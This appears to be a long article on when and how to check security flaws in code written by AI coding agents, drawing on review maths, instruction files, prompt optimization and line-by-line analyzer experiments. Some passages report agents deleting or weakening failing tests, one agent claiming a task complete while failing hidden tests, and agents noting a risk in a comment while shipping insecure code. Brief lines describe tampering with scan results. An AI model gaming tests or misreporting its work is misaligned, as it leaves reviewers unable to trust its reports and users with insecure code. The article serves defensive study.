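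Menzies and colleagues thought that faster tools for restructuring code had already made late changes easier than in the 1970s, and agents may have made them easier still. If an agent can rebuild the upload handler in ten minutes, the team could let it finish, run every check once on the complete change and discard whatever fails. *SecureForge* (2026) tested a version of this. When static analysis found an error at commit time, the researchers gave the model the line number and had it generate the code again, until the scan found no errors or the retries passed 36. This method does not always work quickly, since a few attempts with an optimized prompt left errors in fewer scenarios than 30 attempts with ordinary prompts.

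Snyk objects that each late repair needs another round of checks, and that most organizations' tests cover too little for a repair to merge without a person reading it. This is a fair objection for repairs that touch many files, but ordinary changes require little extra reading. If 5% of changes contain a flaw and reviewers catch 60% of the flaws they see, reviewers who read 40 changes a week will send back 1.2 on average, so second readings add about 3% to their work.

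Easy rewriting therefore weakens the case for checking early for flaws that a later check will catch before merge. It does not help with flaws that nobody finds, and late checks may find few flaws if people examine only a fraction of the changes.

### Counting the vulnerabilities that escape

A short formula shows when that fraction becomes a problem. Suppose agents submit *N* changes a week and a share *v* of them contain one vulnerability each, which makes *Nv* vulnerabilities. An early check catches a share *e* of these, and the agent repairs them, leaving *Nv*(1 − *e*). People then closely examine a fraction *r* of the changes and catch a share *d* of the vulnerabilities in them, so they remove *rd* of what remains. The expected number of escaped vulnerabilities is:

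*E = N v (1 − e)(1 − r d)*

The invoice company can calculate *E* for two different weeks. All these numbers are invented: 5% of changes are flawed (*v* = 0.05), reviewers catch 60% of the flaws in the changes they examine (*d* = 0.6), and they have time for 40 reviews a week. At first, the company has no early check.

- **With 40 changes,** reviewers examine all of them. The changes contain 2 vulnerabilities, reviewers catch 1.2, and 0.8 escape.
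- **With 200 changes,** reviewers examine a fifth of them. The changes contain 10 vulnerabilities, reviewers still catch 1.2, and 8.8 escape.

Five times as many changes lead to eleven times as many escapes, because reviewers still catch the same number of flaws. Each change after the 40th adds 0.05 escapes.

An early check that catches 30% of the vulnerabilities (*e* = 0.3) prevents 0.24 escapes a week at 40 changes and 2.64 at 200. One review of a randomly chosen change catches 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 vulnerabilities, so the early check prevents as many escapes as 8 extra reviews would in the quiet week and 88 in the busy one, which is more than twice what the reviewers can do. The case for early checks therefore depends mostly on volume, and a team that reviews every change gains little from them.

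The busy team can also reduce escapes without installing anything if it stops choosing changes to review at random. If it can identify 40 changes that contain half of the week's 10 vulnerabilities, reviewers will catch 60% of those 5, which is 3, and 7.0 will escape. Random reviews alone let 8.8 escape, so an early check would have to catch about 20% of all vulnerabilities to bring that down to roughly 7.0, since 8.8 × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 7.0. With both the 30% check and the better choice of reviews, escapes fall to 4.9.

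It may be optimistic to assume that a fifth of the reviews can catch half the flaws. In the earlier audit example, sensitive changes made up 8% of all changes and contained about 31% of the flaws. A team with those proportions that reviewed every sensitive change and spent its remaining reviews at random would cover 40% of the flaws. At 200 changes a week, 7.6 flaws would escape each week, and an early check would need to catch only 14% of flaws to match that result.

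Projects already choose what to review, though perhaps for reasons other than security. Among projects that merge some pull requests without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 41% of restructuring changes and 25% of bug fixes. Skipping review of test changes is risky because agents sometimes delete or weaken a failing test. OWASP recommends a CI rule that flags deleted tests and drops in the number of assertions, which would send suspicious test changes to a person and let the others pass. It also recommends naming particular reviewers for sensitive files, such as deployment scripts, so that changes to those files go to those reviewers automatically.

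### When two checks find the same flaws

The formula treats the early check and the reviewers as independent, which assumes that reviewers are as good at catching the flaws the scanner misses as they are at catching flaws in general. In practice, a scanner removes the obvious flaws, so *d* may be lower for the rest. A team that measured *d* before installing the early check should measure it again afterwards.

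The weekly saving from the 30% early check depends on how many changes people read. The table shows this saving under three assumptions, with the changes for review chosen at random.

| What the early check catches | Saving at 40 changes | Saving at 200 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Only flaws that reviewers would catch if they read the change | 0 | 2.4 |
| A random mixture (independence) | 0.24 | 2.64 |
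| Only flaws that reviewers would miss | 0.6 | 3.0 |

At 40 changes, a scanner's benefit depends on how much its findings overlap with the reviewers'. A scanner that finds only what reviewers already catch does not reduce the number of escaped flaws, while one that finds what they miss reduces it by three quarters. At 200 changes, overlap hardly matters, because most of the flaws the scanner catches are in changes that no reviewer would have opened. A team too busy to review every change can therefore install an ordinary scanner with some confidence, while a team that reads everything should look for one that finds what its reviewers miss.

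Overlap between two automatic checks is a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose the company already runs a static analyzer as a merge gate and adds the same analyzer, with the same rules, to the agent's session. The early scan catches nothing that the gate would have missed, so *E* does not change, at any volume. The company may still save time, because the agent repairs the flaw before anyone has to look at it. But an early check reduces escapes only if it finds flaws that the gate misses, or leads to repairs of alerts that people would have ignored. The Infer story suggests that the second effect can be large where alerts are only advisory, but it should be close to zero where the gate blocks the merge.

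AWS warns that when one session of an AI model reviews code written by another session of the same model, the two can share blind spots. It recommends using a different model for review where practical. Even a model from another developer may miss some of the same flaws, so a team should plant flaws in code and check how many both models miss before treating the review as independent.

Early checks can also do damage. Snyk acknowledges that an agent that acts on every alert will sometimes rewrite working code in response to a false one, and advises teams to keep less reliable alerts for later stages. The formula doesn't account for this risk or the delay that each scan adds.

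### What each scale shows

An autonomy scale can help with these decisions only if it tracks the quantity that is changing. The scales track different parts of the formula, so teams using different scales can draw different conclusions from the same week.

Grading by the user's role, as Feng and colleagues do, comes closest to showing *r*. A team that defines its roles properly will notice when its developers go from reading every change to approving most of them unread, and will probably respond by protecting review time or choosing more carefully which changes to review. But the roles do not reflect the number of changes. If the company hired enough reviewers to read all 200 changes, its developers would have the same role as in the 40-change week, but 4.0 vulnerabilities would escape instead of 0.8.

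Yegge's ladder and Osmani's orchestration axis grade the number of agents, which is a rough guide to *N*. When a team moves from one agent to a dozen, its level rises and it may well buy an automatic check, but the level does not show whether anybody reads the results. At 200 changes a week, reading only a fifth instead of everything raises escapes from 4.0 to 8.8 with the same number of agents.

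Neither kind of scale measures the harm an escaped flaw does, and the formula counts a flaw on an internal help page the same as one that exposes every invoice. Yoon's question about how easily a team can undo a mistake provides a way to weight flaws by harm. Suppose 20 of the week's 200 changes affect who can open customers' files. At the usual 5% flaw rate, they contain one serious flaw on average. Forty randomly chosen reviews would include four of these changes and catch an average of 0.12 serious flaws. Reviewing all 20 would catch 0.6 and leave half the reviewers' time for other changes. A team that graded only by volume could install a scanner, reduce *E* by 30% and still leak the invoices, because the scanner does not detect missing permission checks.

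### From level to first check

The table below applies this reasoning to Feng and colleagues' five roles. It lists checks in two columns because the upload feature's two flaws, the path traversal and the missing permission check, need different checks. The table is an inference from the premises and the formula, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Level | Earliest useful check for flaws that a scanner can find | Earliest useful check for flaws that depend on intent |
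|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Before merge, in CI | Before merge, by a second reader, since the developer already applies the rules while writing |
| 2. Collaborator | Before merge, in CI | While the agent writes, by the developer who edits alongside it |
| 3. Consultant | At hand-over, on the whole change | Before the agent writes, in the developer's answers to its questions |
| 4. Approver | At hand-over, and on each edit if the task is long | Before the agent writes, in the request or an approved plan |
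| 5. Observer | On each edit, and again on the whole change | Before the agent writes, as a standing rule with tests that the agent did not write |

At Levels 1 and 2, a person sees most of the code as it appears, so an early scan mostly repeats work that person is already doing. A team may still like having a scanner in the editor as a convenience. At Level 3, the developer first sees the code as a finished change, so a scan at hand-over removes routine flaws before a person spends time on it. That scan can also examine all the new files together, unlike a scan of a single edit.

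Checking each edit is worthwhile when a task is long enough for a flaw to spread within it. These checks suit flaws that a small change in one place can repair. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that alerts during generation helped most with rules whose violations could be fixed this way.

The entries in the second column move to the start of the task faster than those in the first because no later automatic check reliably replaces the developer's knowledge. According to Snyk, which sells a testing service for authorization flaws, finding them requires analyzing the assembled code, which can easily double the length of the agent's loop. Snyk's benchmark ran the same AI review five times over the same code, and nearly half of what the model found on its own turned up in only one run. A sentence in the request takes far less work than repeated analysis,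 but the agent may not follow it, so somebody still has to check the result before merge.

Two adjustments keep the table from being misleading:

- **If changes arrive faster than people can examine them, use the row below.** An approver who reads a fifth of the changes is an observer for the rest.
- **If an escape would do harm that the team cannot undo, start before the agent writes and require a human reader before merge, whatever the level.** For the upload feature, this rule overrides every row.

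The company needs both adjustments during its busy week. Its developers are approvers in name, but with 160 changes unread, it should scan as if they were observers. The 20 changes that affect customers' files need a written access rule, and each needs a reader. If the company can add only one new measure this month, it should start with those 20 changes, because it already has people to read them.

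### How published guidance compares

Little published guidance ties security checks to autonomy levels. The most direct proposal is *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), which sets out six levels for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. At Level 1 a person approves each action, at Level 2 a person approves a whole plan, and at Level 3 the agent works alone within set boundaries. Level 4 requires continuous monitoring and an executive's acceptance of the risk, and Reavis considers Level 5 unsuitable for businesses today. These controls mainly limit what an agent may do, and a team could meet the requirements of Levels 1 to 3 without anyone reading the code the agent writes.

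Reavis adds that capability matters as well as autonomy, and that the ability to execute code might call for sandboxing, resource limits and "output verification" at every level. This agrees with the table, in which every level has some check on the code, but leaves the timing of that check to the organization. Reavis offers the scheme as an invitation to discussion, so it should not be treated as a standard.

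NHIMG, an advisory group on machine identities, draws a looser distinction, suggesting that an assistant on a developer's own machine may need lighter guardrails than an agent that can open pull requests, alter the build process or trigger a release. It also argues that early checks are not enough, because a compromised package or a tampered build can introduce a flaw after the agent has finished. The formula has no term for such flaws.

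AWS organizes its controls by stage instead of autonomy level. Written requirements and scans apply while the agent works, and a second set of scans, an AI review and human approval apply before release. Riskier changes get deeper human review. AWS advises teams to begin with written security requirements and specifications, which it says have the highest impact for the least effort, but it gives no measurements to support that ranking. The advice fits the second column of the table at Levels 3 to 5, but a team at Level 1 would probably gain more from making its CI scans mandatory.

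Guidance from the US standards institute NIST has not filled the gap. According to Anderson, its 2024 guidance on secure development for generative AI, SP 800-218A, covers building AI models but not yet the security of code that agents write. NHIMG cites two broader NIST documents, the AI Risk Management Framework and the SP 800-53 controls catalogue, in support of checks throughout a system's life, but such checks are compatible with almost any arrangement, including all five rows of the table.

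OWASP's advice is the strictest. It requires a person to review every AI-written change before merge, whatever the agent's autonomy level, so *r* is always 1. In its busy week, the company has time for 40 reviews, so it can merge only 40 changes, of which 0.8 on average contain a vulnerability that escapes. The company would be safer, but the other 160 changes, four fifths of what its agents produce, would have to wait. More reviewers or smaller changes could raise the limit, but an early automatic check would not, because OWASP does not accept one as a substitute for review by a person.

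## Setting security requirements before the agent writes

OWASP's rule would limit the invoice company to the 40 changes a week that its people can read. Another way to reduce escapes is to lower *v*, the share of changes that contain a flaw. A team can write security requirements in an instruction file or have a program search for a better system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's request. Anyone who can alter the model can also train it to write safer code.

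In their audit of live applications, Deng and colleagues traced more than half of the vulnerabilities to security requirements that nobody had stated in the request.

### A vague and a testable instruction

A developer who wants a safe upload feature might write this:

> Make sure file uploads are secure and follow best practices.

A testable version takes longer to write:

> When code saves or returns a customer's file, generate the stored name in the application and never put the submitted name in a path. Return or replace a file only if the logged-in customer owns it; otherwise respond "404 Not Found". Customers must still be able to upload and download their own files, whatever the files are called.

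The longer version follows Guo and colleagues' pattern for security rules, which states the situation in which a rule applies, the check that must hold there, and the behaviour that must remain allowed. The situation identifies the code to inspect. The check supplies test inputs and expected results. For example, an upload named `../app/server.py` must leave the program's folder unchanged, and a customer who requests another customer's invoice must get a 404. Testing the allowed behaviour catches code that is secure only because it refuses everything. CI can run these tests on every later change, but no program can decide whether code follows "best practices".

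Guo and colleagues also measured how much specific wording helps. They gave three agents, all running on the same model, Python tasks with a known security trap, and varied the guidance in the prompt.

| Guidance | Runs that produced working code with the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| A one-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 principles in an OWASP guide | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
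| The relevant principle, restated for this kind of code | 16.7% |
| Guidance written for the task itself | 6.9% |

Only the last two improvements were too large to be explained by chance. Guo and colleagues treat the last row as a reference point, because it requires knowing each task's flaw in advance. The invoice company's developer does know about the missing permission check in advance, and can put the rule in the request. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave a model security hints. Naming the type of weakness barely helped, while hints with concrete attack inputs and the expected secure behaviour helped more.

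### What instruction files contain and what enforces them

Many instruction files contain no security requirements. *Agent READMEs* (Li and Kashiwa, 2025) found them in 14.8% of 2,303 files. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found them in an average of about 30% of files across four file formats.

Where a file does contain a security rule, the agent usually has to interpret it. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files and estimated that only 4% to 16% of the security rules in them matched a control built into Claude Code, depending on how close a match was required. A team can turn "never run `npm publish`" into a permission rule, and the harness will then block the command. It cannot do the same with "never commit secrets", because permission rules match commands and file paths, not the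 contents of a commit. The two rules look alike in the file, and the developer gets no feedback about which one is enforced. A team should therefore record beside each rule whether a permission rule, a test, a scanner or nothing enforces it.

There is little evidence that a general rules file improves code by itself. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a test of four agents with the same 278-word file. Three agents' results on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points, which the paper treats as inconclusive rather than as proof that the file has no effect. The fourth reported a task complete while failing most of the hidden tests. Advice about layout is no better supported. According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), nobody had run a controlled test of recommendations such as keeping CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines.

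Rules that have nothing to do with security can also affect it. Vechev and colleagues found that telling agents to follow the structure and style of existing code increased both the harm from insecure neighbouring code and the benefit from secure neighbouring code. Adding a general request for secure code reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. About half of the files in Shanto and colleagues' sample have a section on code style, so a team with an old, insecure download page may be telling its agents to imitate that page.

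### Optimizing a prompt against an analyzer

*SecureForge*, released in May 2026, replaces hand-written security advice with an automated search in three stages:

1. A language model turns entries from MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses into ordinary coding tasks that do not mention attacks. The researchers keep the tasks for which the model under test writes code that triggers an alert in the static analyzer Semgrep.
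2. A model rephrases each task repeatedly, starting each time from an earlier version and favouring versions that still lead to flawed code. This produces about 80,000 varied prompts.
3. An optimizer tries out a system prompt on such tasks. It passes Semgrep's findings, including the type of weakness and the line numbers, to a language model, which revises the prompt. The optimizer keeps the versions that do best and repeats the process.

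On new tasks, the optimized prompts reduced the rate of code with alerts by up to 48%, and the code passed its functional tests about as often as before. Simply asking for secure code reduced alerts less, and even when the request named the weakness, over 13% of the code that passed its tests still had an alert. The researchers estimate that a search costs $150 on average, but the 50 million tokens they mention would cost $750 at their stated price.

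In the commit-time loop described earlier, a few attempts with the optimized prompt did better than 30 attempts with ordinary prompts. Both conditions used the analyzer, so the result supports adding a better prompt to a scan, not replacing the scan.

All these gains are reductions in Semgrep alerts, and Semgrep also guided the search. Testing on new tasks rules out a prompt that only contains answers to the old ones, but a prompt could still teach the model to write the same flaw in a form that Semgrep doesn't recognize. Fewer alerts mean that the code matches fewer known bad patterns, but the count doesn't measure how many of the remaining alerts are false or how many flaws have no pattern. For example, an upload handler without an ownership check could count as clean both before and after. A second analyzer, or attacks on the running code, would provide a more independent measure.

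The improvement did not extend to code injection or missing authentication. The researchers suspect that authentication depends on design decisions that a single file cannot capture. The invoice service's permission check also depends on such decisions. They tested only new Python code written in one turn, and a prompt optimized for one model may not suit another. If the company already runs Semgrep as a merge gate, an optimized prompt would mainly reduce repair work, because the gate would already stop most of the same flaws.

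### Asking for production-ready code

Deng and colleagues tested simpler changes on 70 vulnerabilities from their audit. For each one, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each of eight configurations three times per vulnerability and judged by hand whether the flaw had returned.

| Configuration | Runs in which the flaw returned |
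|---|---|
| Short request from a non-expert (baseline) | 25.7% |
| Baseline plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Baseline with a set of security instructions added to the harness | 11.9% |
| Baseline plus a request for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Baseline plus a request to review the changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

The other two configurations changed the model. A weaker model reintroduced the flaw in 39.5% of runs, while a stronger one did no better than the baseline.

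On unstated security rules, the "ready for production" prompt cut failures from 24.2% to 6.1%. When the instructions were insecure, failures rose from 8.3% to 25.0%, but that is a change from one run in 12 to three, on four tasks, and could easily be chance. The pattern is plausible, though, because a request for quality may prompt an agent to add a missing requirement without leading it to overrule an explicit bad one. In one audited project, an instruction in CLAUDE.md was to protect an access key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount and is trivial to break. The agent complied, and the key was exposed in the code.

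"Ready for production" is vague, so its success seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that a one-line reminder hardly helped. But the two experiments used different models, and many of the flaws that Deng and colleagues replayed came from agents building something good enough for a demonstration. Asking for something "ready for production" rules out that standard. The phrase is worth adding to a request, but no later test can establish whether the agent has satisfied it.

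A detailed prompt still needs a security requirement. Judging from their logs, the agents seemed to follow the technical instructions more literally and use less of their own judgment. A developer who specifies the database, routes and page layout of an upload feature should therefore also specify who may open a file.

### Recognizing a risk without acting on it

In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered insecure code, often with a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. In a similar case from the original audit, an application logged people in without checking their password, under a comment that somebody should add the check later.

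The 90 runs, 21% of the total, probably understate how often agents can recognize the flaw, since nobody had asked them to look for it. When Vechev and colleagues did ask, agents found their own flaws in about 70% of cases. An agent told only to "consider security" may therefore describe a risk accurately in a comment and still leave it in the code. A better instruction requires the agent to resolve any risk it mentions before it hands over the work. A developer can also search the agent's summary and comments for risks it acknowledges.

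Results also varied between identical runs. The three repeats gave different results in 123 of the 560 combinations of vulnerability and configuration (70 vulnerabilities, eight configurations). Most of the other combinations were secure every time. The totals imply that between 54% and 66% of the combinations in which the flaw returned at least once also produced a secure result. One good run is therefore weak evidence that a new instruction works. A team should run the same task several times with the instruction and several times without it.

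### Training agents to plan and test for security

To find what secure runs have in common, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the much smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes tasks for which both had written working code. Qwen, whose code was less secure, was less than half as likely to plan or test for the relevant security risk. Among Sol's working solutions, relevant planning and testing were also more common in the secure ones. Security activity in general did not predict success, and general security testing was slightly more common in insecure solutions, perhaps because harder tasks prompted more of it.

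These are correlations, so the researchers then trained Qwen on the missing behaviours. The roughly 1,650 training examples included identifying a feature's security requirements before coding and writing a test that a flawed version would fail. On one set of web-application tasks, Qwen's share of working and secure solutions rose from 18.5% to 32.2%. Training on a similar number of examples without planning or testing exercises raised it to only 24.1%. Qwen did not improve on tasks in existing projects after this first stage of training, scoring 12.7% compared with 13.3% before.

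In a second stage, the model learned from a copy of itself that could see detailed hints about each attack, and its secure share on those tasks rose to 15.3%. It also improved from 7.7% to 19.2% on SusVibes tasks involving types of weakness absent from its training. On another benchmark, this method did better on file uploads and path traversal than one that rewarded the model for passing tests. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the unusually explicit hints for path traversal.

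Training can therefore teach an agent to look for requirements that nobody gave it, but the agent still failed to produce a working, secure solution on four out of five of those unfamiliar tasks. Training also requires access to the model's weights, which customers of Anthropic or OpenAI don't have. Because training affects how well a model finds unstated requirements, those customers have a reason to compare models before choosing one.

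### How far each autonomy level can rely on requirements

The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how much good instructions can help. Suppose specific rules lower the company's flaw rate by as much as the restated principles did for Guo and colleagues, from 5% to about 3%. In a week with 200 changes and 40 random reviews, the number of escaped flaws falls from 8.8 to 5.3. With the rules but no reviews, 6.1 escape. Both figures are optimistic because they assume the team has a rule for every kind of flaw.

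At Feng and colleagues' Levels 1 and 2, written requirements can be the only early security measure, since the developer sees most of the code as it appears and can notice a broken rule. At Level 3, the developer can supply missing rules when the agent asks, but needs to check the finished change to know whether the agent followed them. At Levels 4 and 5, each important requirement needs a test or a control that the agent cannot alter. At every level, work needs more than written requirements before release, unless a missed security flaw would do no harm, as in a prototype with invented data.

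The clearest sign of failure is a recurring type of flaw. In 26.7% of later runs in new sessions, agents in Guo and colleagues' experiments repeated a type of flaw they had already repaired, and none of them saved the lesson unprompted. Anthropic turns flaws found in review into new instructions, but a team that already has a rule should first find out why it failed. If the agent never opened the document containing the rule, the team should move it somewhere more prominent. If the agent read the rule but missed a case, the check needs more precise wording. If valid uploads have started to fail, the rule should state what must remain allowed. Guo and colleagues automated this kind of revision and tested each new version on fresh runs, which reduced the recurrence rate to 11.5%.

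Instructions also go stale. Shanto and colleagues found that 40.4% of the files whose history they studied had only one recorded edit, though a file can stay unchanged because it is still correct. Contradictions with the code or with other files are better evidence. In repositories with instruction files for several agents, 16.1% of the matching sections the researchers compared gave different guidance. If the invoice company adds its ownership rule to CLAUDE.md but not to AGENTS.md, some of its agents won't receive it. Keeping shared rules in one place avoids this, and a small CI script can flag rules that mention files or functions the project no longer contains.

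Unreviewed edits to instruction files are harder to notice because they usually come with other changes. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files, 69% of which also changed other files. In 71.9% of the 2,870, nobody made a substantive comment on the instructions. The true share is probably higher, since the sample included only pull requests that had attracted some comment. AI reviewers are a poor replacement for people. Three agents with access to the whole repository raised at most 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised, and mostly missed outdated, incorrect or unnecessary rules. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) found that harmful edits had small and inconsistent effects on the security of the code, but that agents often did not tell the developer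 about the file's influence. A team can require a separate pull request and a named approver for each change to its instructions.

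## Checking code while the agent writes it

An instruction file states what the code should do, but a tool or reviewer still has to check whether the code does it. A scanner can start checking while the agent is still working. It can run after each line, after each file edit, whenever the agent calls it, or once on the whole change just before hand-over.

### Four ways to scan inside the session

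In a *line check*, the harness runs an analyzer on the code so far each time the model finishes a line. If the analyzer raises an alert, the harness deletes the flagged line and everything after it, gives the model the alert and lets it continue from there. In the upload feature, the harness could delete the line that joins the customer's file name to a folder path before the model writes the next line. The model cannot skip the check, but the analysis has to be fast enough to repeat after every line, which rules out tools such as CodeQL that first build a database of the program. Line checks are still a research technique, and researchers have tested them on single programs, not on agents working through a repository.

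A *file hook* runs after the harness edits a file. The harness starts a scanner on the saved file and passes any alerts to the model, which can fix the problem in its next step. The model cannot decline this check either, but it can bypass it accidentally. If the hook responds only to the harness's editing tool, a file the agent writes through a shell command will not trigger it. A developer may also be able to remove the hook from their own settings.

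Hooks can also run before an action, which is the right time to check a new package. Semgrep's *What Happens to Your AppSec Program When Going from Zero to 60k* (2026) points out that a malicious package can compromise a machine as soon as installation finishes, so a scan after the install is too late. Semgrep, which sells a scanner that works inside AI coding tools, recommends quick checks at every step of code generation and slow AI-driven analysis on a schedule.

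A *callable scan* is a tool that the agent can choose to run. GitHub offers two through its MCP server (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools). According to GitHub's *Secret scanning in AI coding agents via the GitHub MCP Server* (2026), the agent sends its code to GitHub's scanning engine, which returns the location and details of any exposed password or key. This scan became generally available in May and now follows the exceptions a team has set for push protection, GitHub's block on uploads that contain secrets (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *Dependency scanning with GitHub MCP Server is in public preview* (2026) describes the second scan, which compares the project's packages with a database of known vulnerabilities and returns the affected packages and the severity of each problem.

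The agent runs these scans when a prompt or standing instruction leads it to, so it can skip them. Vazquez-Elsayed also warns in *GitHub MCP Scanning Is Here. Your Review Layer Still Matters* (2026) that an attacker who controls the agent's environment could change or suppress a scan's findings. The post was written for Tenki, which sells a code reviewer. For the secret scan, the attacker could tamper only with the request and the reply, because detection runs on GitHub's servers. A merge gate should therefore run its own scan instead of relying on the agent's report of a clean one.

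A *hand-over scan* examines the whole change when the agent has finished, as in GitHub's validation of agent code, described earlier. Since June 2026, agents such as Claude and Codex have followed the repository's Copilot settings for these checks, so an administrator who switches off CodeQL for Copilot also switches it off for them. The checks do not require GitHub's paid security licence. The agent can fail to fix the problems a scan finds, so the team still needs a merge gate.

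| Mechanism | Trigger | What the agent receives | Can it be skipped? | Suitable levels (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line check | A finished line, if the code so far parses | The alert, with the flagged code already deleted | Not by the agent | 4 and 5, once somebody has tested it on full agents |
| File hook | A file edit | Alerts for that file | Not by choice, but edits made through the shell may not trigger it | 5, and 4 on long tasks |
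| Callable scan | The agent's own call | A list of findings | Yes | 1 and 2; only as an extra above that |
| Hand-over scan | The end of the agent's work | Findings for the whole change | Only if an administrator switches it off | 3 to 5 |

The callable scan suits the lowest autonomy levels because a developer is there to ask for it and to notice if it hasn't run. At Level 4 or 5, a missed scan may go unnoticed.

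### An experiment with line checks

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (November 2026), Lunghi, Djire and colleagues tested checking code line by line. Their harness ran the analyzer Semgrep, with 225 security rules, after every line that left the code in a valid state. They compared two ways of passing Semgrep's alerts to the model.

With the Comment strategy, the model introduces each block of code with a comment that begins "We will now". When Semgrep raises an alert, the harness goes back to the last such comment and adds another below it, "I will avoid this issue:", followed by Semgrep's message. The model then continues as if it had written the added comment itself.

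Under the Steering strategy, the harness deletes the flagged line and everything after it. Instead of writing such promises into the code, it adds the alert, the type of weakness and a recommended fix to the end of the user's request. A language model wrote the recommendations in advance, one for each rule. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore a recommendation that conflicts with the task. If the same alert comes back, the harness returns to the start of the program, because some mistakes begin with an early decision, such as which package to import. It stops after five rollbacks.

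The researchers compared both strategies with unguided generation and with three methods that revise a finished program:

- **FDSP** gives the model a report from another analyzer, Bandit, asks for several candidate fixes and repeats until Bandit finds nothing.
- **Self-Refine** has the model criticize and rewrite its own program without an analyzer.
- **PromSec** rewrites the prompt. It did worse than unguided generation on every model and benchmark.

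The experiments used three Python benchmarks and three models, two from the older Qwen2.5 family and the more capable DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The benchmarks differ in how well the analyzers' alerts match real flaws, and none of the benchmarks uses the guiding analyzer to decide whether a program is secure.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Relation to the analyzers | How the researchers judged security |
|---|---|---|---|
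| RiskyPy | 73 | The analyzers usually flag solutions | A language model, checked against people |
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | The analyzers rarely flag solutions | Security tests |
| BaxBench | 84 | The most common alert contradicts the task | Attacks on the running server |

The RiskyPy judge is the weakest of the three measures. Two engineers labelled the same 50 programs and agreed on 66% of them. The judge's labels matched one engineer's on 74% of the programs and the other's on 72%, so it was about as reliable as a person, but people were not very consistent on these tasks.

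### What the extra tokens buy

Line checks gave their best results with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy. The table counts only the tokens (small units of text) that a model writes, not those it reads.

| Method | Working programs | Working and secure | Tokens, compared with no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 52.5% | 1.0 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 1.7 |
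| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 18.3 |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 66.2% | 9.8 |

FDSP has the highest share of secure programs, but its advantage over Steering is small and requires many more tokens. On 1,000 tasks, Steering would produce 119 more working and secure programs than unguided generation. The extra tokens it used would be enough to write 700 unguided programs, or about 6 for each secure program gained. FDSP would gain 137 secure programs, using enough extra tokens to write 8,800 unguided programs, or about 64 for each one gained. Moving from Steering to FDSP would therefore gain only 18 more secure programs per 1,000 tasks, each requiring as many tokens as about 450 unguided programs. On the 73 tasks tested, a gap that small could easily be chance.

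Steering saved tokens but not time. DeepSeek took about 2 seconds to write a program without guidance and about 19 seconds with Steering, because Steering runs the analyzer and restarts the request after each alert. FDSP took about 16 seconds. On Qwen2.5-72B, which writes more slowly, Steering took only 1.7 times as long as unguided generation.

Steering also reduced the share of programs that worked by 14 percentage points, and the overall result improved only because security rose by more. The models received no test results in this experiment, so an agent that runs the tests after each repair might recover some of the losses.

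The gains depended heavily on the model. No method significantly increased the share of working, secure programs from either Qwen model on any benchmark, and the larger Qwen model was little better than the smaller one at repairing flagged code. With DeepSeek on RiskyPy, Self-Refine achieved nearly as much as Steering, so much of the improvement did not require an analyzer.

### Small fixes and large ones

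Only 11 of the 225 rules interrupted the models under Steering, and their results help explain why alerts work for some flaws and not others. This table includes four of these rules and counts only programs that worked but were insecure without the alert. Each percentage is a share of all the programs in which the rule interrupted the model, including repeated runs of the same task.

| Alert | What a repair involves | DeepSeek: became secure / stopped working | Qwen2.5-72B: became secure / stopped working |
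|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe XML parser | Swapping one package for another | 30% / 2% | 9% / 6% |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | Rewriting the surrounding logic | 64% / 0% | 3% / 37% |
| A command passed to the shell as text | Rebuilding the command as a list | 9% / 11% | 2% / 6% |
| A server that listens on all network addresses | Nothing, because the task requires it | 0% / 23% | 0% / 16% |

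Swapping the XML parser was the only repair that did more good than harm on two of the three models. The rule's official severity did not predict this, since the analyzer labels both the XML and shell alerts as errors. A team that enables all the "critical" rules first may therefore include some that its agent handles badly.

The counts also understate the damage from false alerts, because the researchers classified a false alert as having no effect if the program was already secure and stopped working afterward.

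### Flaws without an alert, and alerts without a flaw

On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the models' working programs failed a security test. The analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs, so even perfect repairs to every flagged program would have left more than 94% of them insecure. The missing permission check in the upload feature is also a flaw that analyzers don't flag, so a line check has no alert to send to the agent.

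False alerts can lead a model to break working code. Developers who see too many of them start ignoring warnings, but a model is more likely to act on them. The BaxBench tasks require a server to listen on all network addresses, because it runs in a container and would otherwise be unreachable from outside. Semgrep flags this setting. The prompt told the models to put the task first, but they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases.

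Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. With DeepSeek, Steering reduced the share of BaxBench applications that the attacks broke into from 32.1% to 22.2%, but it also reduced the share that worked from 65.9% to 48.0%, because nobody, including the attackers, could reach the affected servers. The share that was both working and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

An agent's own tests can miss this kind of fault. A server that accepts connections only from its own machine passes every test on that machine but fails when the company deploys it. Telling the model to ignore conflicting alerts did not prevent this, so the team has to remove the rules that trigger those alerts before the alerts reach the model.

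### Warning the model while it reasons

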